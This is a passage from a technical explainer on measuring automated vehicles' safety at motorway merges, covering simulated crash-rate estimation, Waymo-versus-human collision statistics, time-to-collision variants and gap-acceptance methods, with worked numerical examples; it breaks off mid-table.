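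The gain depends on knowing which behaviour is dangerous. If the automated vehicle also had a single collision with a follower who yielded, that collision would carry a weight of 1.998 and raise the estimate from 0.0002 to about 0.0022. It would count for more than the other hundred collisions combined. The estimate would still be correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but any single result would be unreliable.

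The true probabilities must also be right. If followers actually refuse in 1 of every 200 merges, the real collision rate is five times the estimate, and more tests would not reveal the error.

In real traffic, several vehicles make new choices many times a second. At each step, the Michigan method selects the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. For each vehicle, it multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash, then adds the results. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent for the vehicle with the highest total, while the others drive normally. The weight for a whole run is the product of the weights at each step.

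This calculation estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the automated vehicle. It would not single out situations that people handle easily but in which the software may fail, so the researchers also include some ordinary behaviour.

They also adjust the simulated traffic to match real crash records. For instance, simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice one of their six nearest neighbours, and the researchers change how often such errors happen until the simulated crashes show the same mix of types as real ones. This makes the traffic more realistic, but followers at a particular on-ramp may still refuse to yield more or less often than real drivers do.

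### Collision rates on public roads

Deployed vehicles provide evidence that doesn't depend on a traffic model. The IIHS study compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. It left out interstates and freeways (the US equivalents of motorways) because the vehicles did not yet drive on them without a human driver.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
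|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%. At the human rate, its vehicles would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was about 3 or 4% higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. One crash fewer would have put it 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

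Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* criticizes the comparison because the two data sets differ greatly in size and the crash reports needed a lot of cleaning. The difference in size is not a serious problem, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's 64 crashes, and a smaller human data set would not have improved the comparison.

To clean the data, three researchers had to judge from short and often vague descriptions whether a person would have called the police after each crash. They excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if they had wrongly excluded 139 of these, or 45%.

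They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 16% of the excluded crashes across all companies. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The judgements affect the size of Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to account for all of it.

Differences in where people and Waymo drive are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other places that were then outside Waymo's service area. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences between cities may partly reflect inconsistent police reporting, and calls the human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the average driver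 does not make a vehicle safe, since that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

Waymo's own comparison uses a different human benchmark, adjusted for where in each city its vehicles drive and for injury crashes that people never report. This gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.49 in the IIHS study. Waymo also counts more of its own injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.28. Although the two comparisons cover different periods, the reduction is almost the same, at 82% and 81%, so the ratio seems more robust than either rate.

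However, fewer people are at risk of injury in a driverless vehicle. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo vehicle was empty. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as concluding that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

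### What these figures mean for merging

The IIHS study contains no motorway merges and has no count of the lane changes and roundabout entries that the vehicles made on other roads, so nobody can calculate a collision rate per merge from it.

Crash types give an indirect indication of merging safety. Waymo's rate of sideswipes was 77% below the human rate, and its rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower, though the second figure is based on only two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, with a 95% range from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Waymo's larger data set, which also covers only surface streets, has a similar pattern. It had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles moving sideways relative to each other, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones.

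The smallest improvement is therefore in the type of crash that threatens the follower in the example merge. This does not prove a weakness in merging, because Waymo's vehicles were stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, and many drivers who hit them from behind may have failed to stop in a queue. To separate those crashes from crashes caused by merging, an evaluator would need to know what each vehicle was doing in the seconds before impact.

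Still, a collision count has an advantage over every other measure of safety, because collisions are the harm engineers want to prevent. An evaluator does not have to assume that a short distance between vehicles or hard braking predicts injury. The count also covers failures nobody thought to measure, whether they began with a faulty sensor, a bad prediction or a driver who misread what the automated vehicle was about to do.

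But the count can miss crashes that a merge causes among other vehicles. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes that involved contact with its own vehicle. If the follower in the example merge braked hard and the car behind ran into it, that crash would not count.

Dangerous driving can also go on for some time without causing a crash. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways on 11 November 2026, a year after the company began offering public rides on them. The department cited repeated incursions into active construction zones, including one in which three vehicles entered a closed section of Highway 101. Waymo said that the incidents there involved no collisions or injuries. The behaviour led regulators to act, but it would have added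 nothing to a collision count.

The ban also delays evidence on motorway merging. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second halt in California that year. Waymo had already considered its freeway miles too few to compare separately with human drivers.

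## Computing time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the unit of Hayward's scale of danger. Green, in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, quotes the original definition, the time two vehicles would need to collide if they "continue at their present speed and on the same path". For vehicles in one lane, this gives a simple formula:

TTC = d / (v₂ − v₁), if v₂ > v₁

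Here d is the distance from the front of the rear vehicle to the back of the vehicle ahead, v₂ is the speed of the rear vehicle, and v₁ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The difference v₂ − v₁ is the closing speed.

In the example merge, the follower's TTC at entry is 20/5 = 4.0 seconds. The leader is faster than the merging vehicle, so the formula would give 15/(25 − 28) = −5 seconds for that pair. A negative value does not correspond to a future collision, so the TTC is undefined. Some researchers record the TTC as infinite in such cases, and others leave it blank.

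An evaluator can also use the inverse of TTC and enter zero for a pair that is not closing. The inverse is 0.25 per second for the follower in the example merge. Chin and colleagues used the inverse in a 1991 video study of expressway merges in Singapore, which Yang, Ozbay and Bartin (2010) describe in *Application of Simulation-Based Traffic Conflict Analysis for Highway Safety Evaluation*.

Small differences in method change the TTC. Tracking software often reports the distance between the fronts of two vehicles, which is 25 m for the follower and the merging vehicle. Forgetting to subtract the merging vehicle's 5 m length would give a TTC of 5.0 seconds instead of 4.0. Timing the entry from the merging vehicle's centre instead of its nearest corner would lower the first TTC to 3.1 seconds. Studies can also exclude very slow closing, as *hia-gat (2026)*, a study of conflicts on freeways,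 does by computing TTC only when the closing speed exceeds 0.5 feet per second (0.15 m/s). At that speed, a 20 m gap would take over two minutes to close.

### The lowest value and the value when braking starts

*Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, describes how Hayward plotted TTC against time during an encounter. The curve falls as the vehicles approach each other, reaches a minimum, then rises after one of them brakes or swerves. The minimum TTC shows how close in time the vehicles came to colliding.

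The Swedish technique instead uses the TTC when evasive action starts, also called time to accident, which Hydén suggested in 1977. We can compare the two measures by using three different followers in the example merge. In each case the merging vehicle stays at 25 m/s, and the follower brakes until the speeds match.

| Follower | Reaction time | Braking | TTC when braking starts | Minimum TTC | Smallest distance |
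|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 8.75 m |
| Gentle | 1 s | 1 m/s² | 3.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.5 m |
| Late | 2 s | 2 m/s² | 2.0 s | 1.9 s | 3.75 m |

The prompt and gentle drivers start braking in the same situation, so they have the same TTC at that moment. The gentle driver's TTC keeps falling because braking at 1 m/s² is too weak to offset the shrinking distance at first. Minimum TTC therefore depends partly on how well the follower responded. It also ranks the late driver as closer to a collision than the gentle driver, although the gentle driver ended up nearer to the merging vehicle.

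Neither reading is well suited to judging the merging vehicle alone. The automated vehicle made the same merge in all three cases, but its score ranges from 1.9 to 3.0 seconds. The TTC at entry is 4.0 seconds in every case, which makes it the fairest of the three measures for judging the decision to enter. It would not show whether the merging vehicle braked unnecessarily a second later.

Most researchers who work with recorded positions use the minimum TTC. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, attribute this to convenience, since software can easily find the lowest value but has trouble detecting when a driver began to react. They prefer the TTC at the start of evasive action for two reasons. First, a collision is still possible at that moment, whereas the minimum is known only after the vehicles have missed each other.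 Second, once a driver has started to brake, the assumption of unchanged motion is false, which makes later values less reliable.

They also cite a 1991 experiment in which Kruysse stopped videos of traffic conflicts at different stages. The opening stage gave viewers enough information to predict their final rating of the conflict's severity, and the later stages added little.

Johnsson and Laureshyn tested a program that detects the start of evasive action. It compares each road user's path with the paths of people who made the same manoeuvre undisturbed, and treats the moment when no similar path remains as the start of evasive action. Its results closely matched those of four human observers on the 19 encounters between turning vehicles and cyclists that the researchers used to tune it. But it failed when a road user was already reacting to someone else. This is a serious limitation for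 merging, because a follower in dense traffic is usually adjusting to the vehicle ahead before anyone enters from the ramp. The merging vehicle also normally accelerates, so its acceleration alone does not show that it was avoiding a collision.

### What the one-lane formula misses

Two cars travelling at 25 m/s with 3 m between them have no TTC, because neither is gaining on the other. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) lists this as one of the measure's two major shortcomings. If the car in front braked at 3 m/s² and the driver behind braked equally hard after a one-second reaction time, the cars would collide 1.5 seconds after the first began braking. An automated vehicle could therefore merge 3 m behind another car at the same speed, and the merge would not appear in a table of TTC values.

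The formula also leaves out acceleration and braking. Suppose the merging vehicle starts braking at 3 m/s² as it enters, perhaps because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the follower stays at 30 m/s. The speeds at that instant are still 25 and 30 m/s, so the TTC is 4.0 seconds, but the vehicles collide after about 2.35 seconds. Recalculating the TTC during braking reduces the error, but the value is still too high. After one second the distance is 13.5 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s, which gives a TTC of 1.7 seconds when only 1.35 remain.

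The same TTC can describe a mild situation or a violent one. If the merging vehicle entered at 10 m/s, 80 m ahead of the follower, the closing speed would be 20 m/s and the TTC would still be 4.0 seconds. With the same reaction time, the follower would have to brake four times as hard as in the example merge, and a collision without braking would happen at four times the closing speed. According to Davis and colleagues, researchers in Sweden encountered this problem when they extended their method from urban junctions to faster rural ones. Svensson and Hydén later graded severity by TTC divided by closing speed, with lower values indicating more severe conflicts. This ratio is 0.8 for the example merge and 0.2 for the faster one.

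Sideswipes are a problem because the formula contains no sideways distance. Suppose the follower's front bumper is 3 m behind the merging vehicle's rear bumper when the merging vehicle starts to move across. Their sides are 1.7 m apart, the follower is closing at 5 m/s, and the merging vehicle moves sideways at 1 m/s. The follower's front draws level with the merging vehicle's rear after 0.6 seconds, and their sides touch after 1.7 seconds.

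If the evaluator ignores the lanes, the formula predicts a rear-end collision after 0.6 seconds, but none would happen. If the evaluator waits until the merging vehicle crosses the line, the follower is already alongside, so there is no bumper-to-bumper distance to divide by the closing speed.

TTC requires a collision course, but road users may also take evasive action when they would narrowly miss each other, as Borsos, Farah and colleagues point out in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*. If a driver on a roundabout brakes for a vehicle that would have entered just behind them, the encounter has no TTC, even though it evidently alarmed the driver.

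### Adding acceleration

Ozbay, Yang and colleagues, in *Derivation and Validation of New Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measure*, proposed modified time to collision (MTTC) in 2008. It assumes that both vehicles keep their present acceleration instead of their present speed. If Δv is the closing speed and Δa is the rear vehicle's acceleration minus that of the vehicle ahead, the distance closed after t seconds is Δv·t + ½Δa·t². Setting this equal to d and solving for the earliest time gives:

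MTTC = [−Δv + √(Δv² + 2Δa·d)] / Δa

When Δa is zero, MTTC equals ordinary TTC. When Δa is negative, the closing speed is falling, and the vehicles collide only if Δv is positive and Δv² is at least 2|Δa|d.

For the merging vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² on entry, Δv is 5 m/s, Δa is 3 m/s² and d is 20 m. The formula gives (−5 + √145)/3, or 2.35 seconds, which is the true time to contact. MTTC can also indicate danger when the rear vehicle is slower. If the leader in the example merge brakes at 3 m/s² while the merging vehicle holds 25 m/s, ordinary TTC is undefined at first, but MTTC is 4.3 seconds. Yang and colleagues list the combinations of speed and acceleration for two vehicles in a lane. They classify a conflict as certain whenever the vehicle ahead brakes and the one behind keeps its speed, regardless of which is faster at the start.

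Constant acceleration can be a poor assumption, however. Suppose the merging vehicle is accelerating at 2 m/s², as many vehicles do at this point. MTTC then predicts no collision with the follower, which is reasonable because the merging vehicle would match the follower's speed after 2.5 seconds, with almost 14 m still between them. But it predicts a collision with the leader after 5.7 seconds, when the merging vehicle would be travelling at 36 m/s (about 131 km/h), although any sensible driver or planner would stop accelerating well before then.

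Acceleration is also hard to measure because software usually calculates it from changes in measured speed, which already contains errors. If neither vehicle in the example merge is accelerating but the measured Δa is 1 m/s², MTTC is 3.1 seconds instead of 4.0. If the error is in the other direction, the calculation predicts no collision. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite van der Horst's 1990 work to argue that assuming constant acceleration tends to make predictions less realistic. Evaluators should therefore report MTTC alongside ordinary TTC, especially when one vehicle is clearly braking.

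Neither formula gives a value for two cars 3 m apart that have equal speed and equal acceleration. Guo and colleagues describe a variant by Xie and colleagues, TTC with disturbance, which is the time to collision if the vehicle ahead is suddenly disturbed. If the disturbance is braking at 3 m/s² and the rear car does not respond, the two cars collide after 1.4 seconds. This exposes the danger, but the result depends on the braking rate the evaluator picks, and at 6 m/s² it would be 1.0 second.

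Observing what other drivers did in the same place can give a more realistic prediction. Johnsson and Laureshyn match a vehicle to earlier undisturbed paths and calculate a TTC for each possible continuation. Suppose a merge has ten equally likely continuations, of which six lead to a collision after 4 seconds, two lead to a collision after 6 seconds and two lead to no collision. The probability of a collision course is 80%, and the average TTC over the eight continuations that end in a collision is (6 × 4 + 2 × 6)/8 = 4.5 seconds. The method needs recordings from the same site. It also stops working once evasive action starts, because the earlier drivers had nothing to avoid.

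### Predicting movement in two dimensions

Two-dimensional TTC predicts sideways as well as forward movement. Guo and colleagues developed a version for lane changes that assumes both vehicles keep their speed and direction. It involves two calculations:

Lengthwise time = bumper-to-bumper distance / lengthwise closing speed

Sideways time = distance between the sides / sideways closing speed

The lengthwise time counts only if the vehicles would overlap sideways at that moment, since otherwise one would pass beside the other. Likewise, the sideways time counts only if they would overlap lengthwise. Two-dimensional TTC is the smaller of the times that count. The predicted collision is rear-end if this is the lengthwise time and a sideswipe if it is the sideways time.

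In the sideswipe example, the lengthwise time is 3/5 = 0.6 seconds. The sides would still be 1.1 m apart then, so the vehicles would not collide. The sideways time is 1.7/1 = 1.7 seconds. By then the follower would have gained 8.5 m, putting its front bumper 0.5 m ahead of the merging vehicle's. Both vehicles are 5 m long, so they would overlap lengthwise, and the method correctly predicts a sideswipe after 1.7 seconds.

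The published formula checks for overlap in only one direction. It requires the remaining front-to-front distance to be less than a vehicle length, and a large negative distance also satisfies this condition. If the follower were closing at 15 m/s, it would be 17.5 m ahead of the merging vehicle after 1.7 seconds, but the formula would still indicate a sideswipe. Using the absolute value of the distance corrects this by checking the overlap in both directions.

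Other researchers reach the same result geometrically. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts (2026)* draws a rectangle around each vehicle, measures the shortest distance between the rectangles along the direction of their relative motion, and divides it by the relative speed to get the TTC. *Analysis of lane-change conflict between cars and trucks at merging section (2022)* starts from the vehicles' corners, because the first contact always involves at least one corner.

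The one-lane formula can be far off when vehicles do not travel in a straight line. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) compared it with a more detailed, three-dimensional prediction of vehicle movement. The difference reached 300% for TTC values above 1.5 seconds and was about 20% for values below that. Even a 20% error can cause an ordinary encounter to be counted as a near miss. If the true value is 1.6 seconds, a result 20% too low would be 1.3 seconds, which falls below a threshold of 1.5 seconds.

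Two-dimensional TTC is sensitive to errors in sideways speed because sideways speeds are small. If the sideways speed in the sideswipe example were recorded as 1.5 m/s instead of 1.0, the predicted time would be 1.1 seconds. At 0.5 m/s, the method would predict no collision, because the follower would have driven past before the sides met. Guo and colleagues had to smooth the lane-position data from their test cars for this reason. They also assumed that all cars were 4.8 m long and 1.6 m wide, so wider vehicles would touch earlier than predicted.

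Assuming constant direction can also make two-dimensional TTC miss a collision. Suppose the target lane in the example merge is 3.6 m wide, both vehicles are 1.8 m wide, and the follower is in the middle of the lane. If the merging vehicle is moving sideways at 1.0 m/s at the moment of entry, two-dimensional TTC is 4.0 seconds, the same as the one-lane value. At 1.2 m/s, the calculation shows no collision because the merging vehicle would drift clear of the follower's path before the follower arrived. But the merging vehicle would actually straighten up in the lane, and the follower would hit it after 4.0 seconds if neither changed speed. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the one-lane value once the merging vehicle has entered.

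Adding acceleration in both dimensions can help when a vehicle is already straightening up or following a curve. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety (2025)* does this for roundabouts, treating acceleration as a vector. If the merging vehicle in the sideswipe example were losing 0.5 m/s of sideways speed every second, it would stop drifting after moving 1.0 m across, and the sides would never touch. But this method needs sideways acceleration, which is even harder to measure than sideways speed.

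### Articulated lorries

Guo and colleagues' method also assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction. This is a reasonable approximation for two cars during a gradual lane change, but not for an articulated lorry, whose tractor and trailer can point in different directions. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) corrects the method for differences in direction and then extends it to lorries.

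The correction measures everything from the point of view of the car behind. If the vehicle ahead has length l and width w and is turned by an angle θ relative to the car, its dimensions in the formulas become:

Lengthwise reach = l cos θ − (w/2) sin θ

Sideways reach = l sin θ + (w/2) cos θ

Both are measured from the middle of its front edge, and its speed is converted to the car's frame of reference in the same way. The sign of the angle depends on which way the vehicle points, so the correction can make the predicted contact earlier or later.

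Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is beside a trailer 13.2 m long and 2.5 m wide. The middle of the trailer's front edge is 4.0 m to the side of the car's centre line, and the two are closing sideways at 1 m/s. If the trailer is parallel to the car, the time to contact is (4.0 − 1.25 − 0.9)/1 = 1.85 seconds. If the trailer is turned by 5° so that its rear is nearer the car, it extends 2.4 m towards the car from the middle of its front edge, instead of 1.25 m, and the time falls to 0.7 seconds. This can happen on a roundabout, where the trailer cuts inside the path of the tractor.

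To find the TTC for a whole lorry, Behera and colleagues first calculate the time until the car would touch the tractor. They then move the tractor forward in small steps, work out where the trailer would be at each step, and check whether the car would touch the trailer first. The lorry's TTC is the shorter of the two times. One version of the calculation assumes constant speed and another assumes constant acceleration.

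They tested both versions in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 30 collisions between a car and a lorry that cut in ahead of it. Half were sideswipes and half were rear-end collisions. The existing method, applied separately to the tractor and trailer, predicted all 30 collisions but recognised only 7 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes. The new versions recognised 14, missing one that involved a late lane change.

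| Average error 1.38 s before the collision | Existing method | New, constant speed | New, constant acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswipes | 32.3% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Rear-end collisions | 4.8% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

The researchers chose 1.38 seconds because it was the median daylight reaction time in an earlier study. The new versions were much better for sideswipes and slightly worse for rear-end collisions. In one sideswipe, ordinary TTC at first predicted a collision but stopped doing so about 1.6 seconds before impact, because the car was about to move alongside the trailer.

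All 30 cut-ins ended in a collision, so the test could not show how often the new measure gives false alarms. A measure that predicted a collision for every lorry that changed lanes would also have detected all 30. An evaluator would want to see the new measure applied to ordinary lane changes that ended safely before using it to count near misses.

The simulator also supplied positions, speeds and vehicle sizes that a real system would have to estimate. The vehicles accelerated steadily, which should have favoured the version that assumes constant acceleration, but it did no better overall than the simpler one. Smoothing the acceleration data delayed them by about 0.25 seconds, which is a long time when a collision is one second away. Both versions assume that the tractor keeps its direction during each prediction, so they can mispredict the path of a lorry that is about to straighten up.

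### Measuring how long the danger lasts

Minimum TTC describes a single moment. A follower who stays close to danger for five seconds can have the same minimum as one who gets out of it immediately. In 2001, Minderhoud and Bovy introduced two measures that take duration into account. Both require a threshold, τ, below which a TTC counts as dangerous:

Time-exposed TTC (TET) = sum of Δt over all moments when TTC ≤ τ

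Time-integrated TTC (TIT) = sum of (τ − TTC) × Δt over the same moments

Here Δt is the time between measurements. TET is the total time spent below the threshold. TIT also accounts for how far below it the TTC fell, and its unit is seconds squared. The three followers described earlier give these results with a threshold of 4 seconds, chosen only for illustration:

| Follower | Minimum TTC | TET | TIT |
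|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.0 s | 2.2 s | 1.3 s² |
| Gentle | 2.2 s | 5.3 s | 6.7 s² |
| Late | 1.9 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s² |

The late driver has the lowest minimum TTC, but the gentle driver has the highest TET and TIT because it took so long to match the merging vehicle's speed. An evaluator who looked only at the minimum would miss the gentle driver's longer exposure to low TTC.

TET and TIT are also less sensitive to isolated errors than the minimum TTC. In a recording with ten measurements a second, one false TTC of 0.5 seconds would become the minimum TTC for the whole encounter, but add only 0.1 seconds to TET and 0.35 s² to TIT. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of measures for automated vehicles, rates both as more reliable than TTC alone for this reason.

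TET's main weakness is that it counts all time below the threshold equally. Two seconds at a TTC of 3.9 seconds and two seconds at a TTC of 0.5 seconds both give a TET of 2 seconds, while their TIT values are 0.2 and 7.0 s². But a long, mild encounter can have the same TIT as a short, severe one. Ten seconds at a TTC of 3.5 seconds and 1.4 seconds at a TTC of 0.5 seconds both give about 5 s².

Both also depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 4 to 3 seconds reduces the prompt driver's TET from 2.2 seconds to zero, the gentle driver's from 5.3 to 4.0, and the late driver's from 4.0 to 2.8. Both can also increase with the length of the recording, since dangerous moments have more time to accumulate. Westhofen suggests dividing TET by the recording's duration to correct for this, but adding a minute of empty road would then make the same merge look safer.

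TET and TIT are both calculated from TTC, so they miss any danger that TTC misses. If an automated vehicle merged 3 m behind the leader and matched its speed for a minute, both measures would be zero.

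## Measuring accepted gaps and position in the gap

Gap measurements can reveal a dangerously close merge that TTC misses, because a gap can be measured even when the vehicles are not closing on each other. An evaluator can also measure the gaps that the vehicle refused, which collision counts and TTC for completed merges do not cover.

### Recording accepted and rejected gaps

The evaluator records the size of every gap the merging vehicle could have entered, the speeds of the merging vehicle, the leader and the follower, the length of acceleration lane left, and whether the merging vehicle entered the gap. A gap counts as rejected once it has passed, usually because the follower has drawn level with the merging vehicle. A vehicle that lets two gaps pass and enters the third adds three rows to the dataset.

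Gap size can be measured in metres or seconds. The gap in the example merge is 40 m, which the follower covers in 1.3 seconds at 30 m/s. Junction studies often use the headway instead, which runs from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, including the length of the leader. If the leader is 5 m long, the headway is 45 m or 1.5 seconds. An evaluator who compares a vehicle's gaps with published values has to check whether the publication used gaps or headways.

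Accepted gaps are easier to find in the data than rejected ones, but on their own they are a poor measure of drivers' caution because they also depend on the gaps that traffic offers. TU Delft's course chapter *Gap-acceptance theory and models* illustrates this with overtaking on a two-lane road. In its example, the smallest gap that drivers would accept varies evenly from 7 to 13 seconds, with a median of 10, and the oncoming traffic offers gaps spread evenly between 5 and 15 seconds. The median accepted gap is then about 12 seconds, because drivers accept every long gap but only some of the short ones. If the traffic offered more long gaps, the median would rise even though the drivers were no more cautious. On a nearly empty motorway, reckless and timid drivers would both accept gaps of a minute, so their accepted gaps would not distinguish them.

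This mistake appeared in official guidance. According to TU Delft, the 1985 edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard US handbook, defined the critical gap as the median headway that drivers accept. The 2000 edition improved the definition.

### Estimating the critical gap

The critical gap is the smallest gap a driver would accept, and nobody can observe it directly. Suppose five drivers wait in turn to enter a road, and an observer records these gaps in seconds:

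| Driver | Rejected gaps | Accepted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.5, 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.0, 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5, 3.5 | 7.0 |

The median accepted gap is 5.0 seconds. Three methods that also use the rejected gaps give lower answers.

Raff's method compares two curves plotted against gap length: the number of accepted gaps shorter than a given length, which rises, and the number of rejected gaps longer than it, which falls. Raff took the critical gap to be the length at which the curves cross. In this data set, one accepted gap (3.5 seconds) is shorter than 3.75 seconds and one rejected gap (4.5 seconds) is longer, so the curves meet between 3.5 and 4.0 seconds.

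The method is simple, but it counts each driver once for every gap they refuse. If driver 3 had refused three gaps of 4.5 seconds instead of one, the crossing would move to 4.5 seconds, even though we would know nothing more about anyone's critical gap.

Maximum likelihood avoids this by using just two numbers per driver. If drivers are consistent, each driver's critical gap lies between the largest gap rejected and the gap accepted. Driver 3's is between 4.5 and 6.0 seconds, however many shorter gaps went by first. The evaluator assumes that critical gaps follow a curve F(g), the share of drivers whose critical gap is below g, and chooses the curve that maximises this product over all drivers:

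L = product of [F(accepted gap) − F(largest rejected gap)]

With an S-shaped logistic curve, F(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−(g − m)/s)), the best fit has a median m of about 3.9 seconds and a spread s of about 0.45 seconds. The five probabilities are then 0.80, 0.29, 0.20, 0.44 and 0.71, and their product is 0.014. With the same spread but a median of 5.0 seconds, the product would be 0.0009, making the observations about 16 times less likely. TU Delft recommends maximum likelihood because it passed a test on simulated data, where the true answer was known, and many well-regarded methods failed.

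A logit model treats every offered gap as a separate yes-or-no decision and fits the probability of a yes. For the 14 gaps in the table, the result is roughly:

Probability of accepting = 1/(1 + e^(−2(g − 4)))

In the logit model, the probability of accepting a gap is 12% at 3 seconds, 50% at 4 seconds and 88% at 5 seconds. The critical gap is the one with a 50% probability, here 4.0 seconds. The model's main advantage is that it can easily include other variables. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) describes versions for motorway merging that include speed, acceleration and the distance to the end of the ramp. But a basic logit model treats gaps as independent even though several come from the same driver, and it gives extra weight to drivers who reject many gaps.

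The three methods nearly agree here, but five drivers are far too few for a precise estimate. With an automated vehicle, an evaluator may not need to estimate the critical gap, because it can be found directly in a simulator. The evaluator repeats the same merge, lengthening the gap by a tenth of a second each time, until the software accepts it. The result applies to one set of speeds and one position on the ramp, and the evaluator has to repeat the search for others.

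### Why junction methods fit motorway merging imperfectly

These methods were developed for junctions, where a driver stops at a line and the gaps pass one at a time. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives the usual critical gaps at stop-controlled junctions as about 6 seconds to cross a road and 4 seconds to merge into it. On a motorway, the merging driver moves alongside the gaps and can choose between them by speeding up or slowing down. An observer cannot tell when the driver decided, or whether the driver considered a gap that went by.

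Bham (2008), in *Analyzing Microscopic Behavior*, tried to adapt maximum likelihood to 976 lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, made by drivers joining the main lanes or moving over to exit. Bham sampled the available gaps once a second for five seconds before each lane change and measured the lead gap and the lag gap separately, in seconds.

About 30% of drivers were inconsistent, meaning that every gap they rejected was larger than the one they accepted. Across the data, the largest rejected gap averaged 4.0 seconds and the accepted gap 1.3 seconds. Some drivers had presumably not yet reached the place where they meant to change lanes when they rejected the larger gaps.

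Bham dropped the inconsistent drivers and, for the rest, used the largest rejected gap that was smaller than the accepted one, which gave a critical gap of 1.19 seconds. An earlier study that used the largest rejected gap of any size found 1.72 seconds. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which gaps the researcher believes drivers rejected for safety, which the data do not show. Sampling every second also complicates the estimate, because a driver lining up with a gap could be recorded as rejecting it and then accepting it a second later.

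Bham's mean critical values were 1.17 seconds for the lead gap, ahead of the merging vehicle, and 1.26 seconds for the lag gap, behind it. In the example merge, the lead gap is 0.6 seconds at the merging vehicle's speed and the lag gap is 0.67 seconds at the follower's, about half the averages. But drivers vary widely, and on the distributions Bham fitted, about 30% would accept each of these gaps. An evaluator who failed every merge below the average critical gap would therefore fail many merges that human drivers ordinarily make.

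The critical gap also changes with the situation. *Key Variables of Merging Behaviour*, which compares Dutch and French motorways, reviews theories in which each driver's threshold varies with the distance left in the lane, because the approaching end of the lane affects which gaps drivers accept. Zgonnikov et al. (2026) cite studies of natural motorway driving in which the speed of the vehicle in the target lane also affected this choice. *Modeling and Predicting Stochastic Merging Behaviors at Freeway On-Ramp Bottlenecks* found, on expressways in Shanghai and Los Angeles, that drivers who reject more than one gap have a large effect on the estimated critical gap, so excluding them or counting only their last rejection would change the estimate.

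Other drivers can also create a gap. Lee's MIT thesis, *Modeling gap acceptance at freeway merges*, classifies merges in congested traffic as normal, forced or cooperative. In a cooperative merge the follower makes room, and in a forced merge the merging driver starts moving across before there is enough room. The gap recorded at entry may be the same in all three cases, for example 20 m. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to see how the gap changed over the previous few seconds and which driver changed it.

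### Position in the gap

Two vehicles can accept the same gap and enter it in very different places. The gap position is the lead gap and lag gap at entry, which in the example merge are 15 m ahead and 20 m behind. If the merging vehicle had entered 10 m further forward, it would have had 5 m ahead and 30 m behind, and if it had entered 10 m further back, 25 m ahead and 10 m behind. The accepted gap would be recorded as 40 m in all three cases.

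The follower is closing at 5 m/s, so its TTC is 6 seconds for the forward position, 4 seconds for the actual one and 2 seconds for the rear one. This favours entering further forward, especially as the leader is drawing away. But the forward position is only 5 m, or 0.2 seconds, behind the leader, so the merging vehicle would have almost no time to respond if the leader braked. The middle of a gap is therefore not always the safest place in it. Bham's drivers left slightly more time behind them than ahead, on average 1.35 seconds behind and 1.24 seconds ahead, which Bham attributed to the difficulty of judging a vehicle seen in a mirror.

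There does not appear to be a standard measure of gap position, and researchers record it in whatever form suits their question:

| Study | Record of position |
|---|---|
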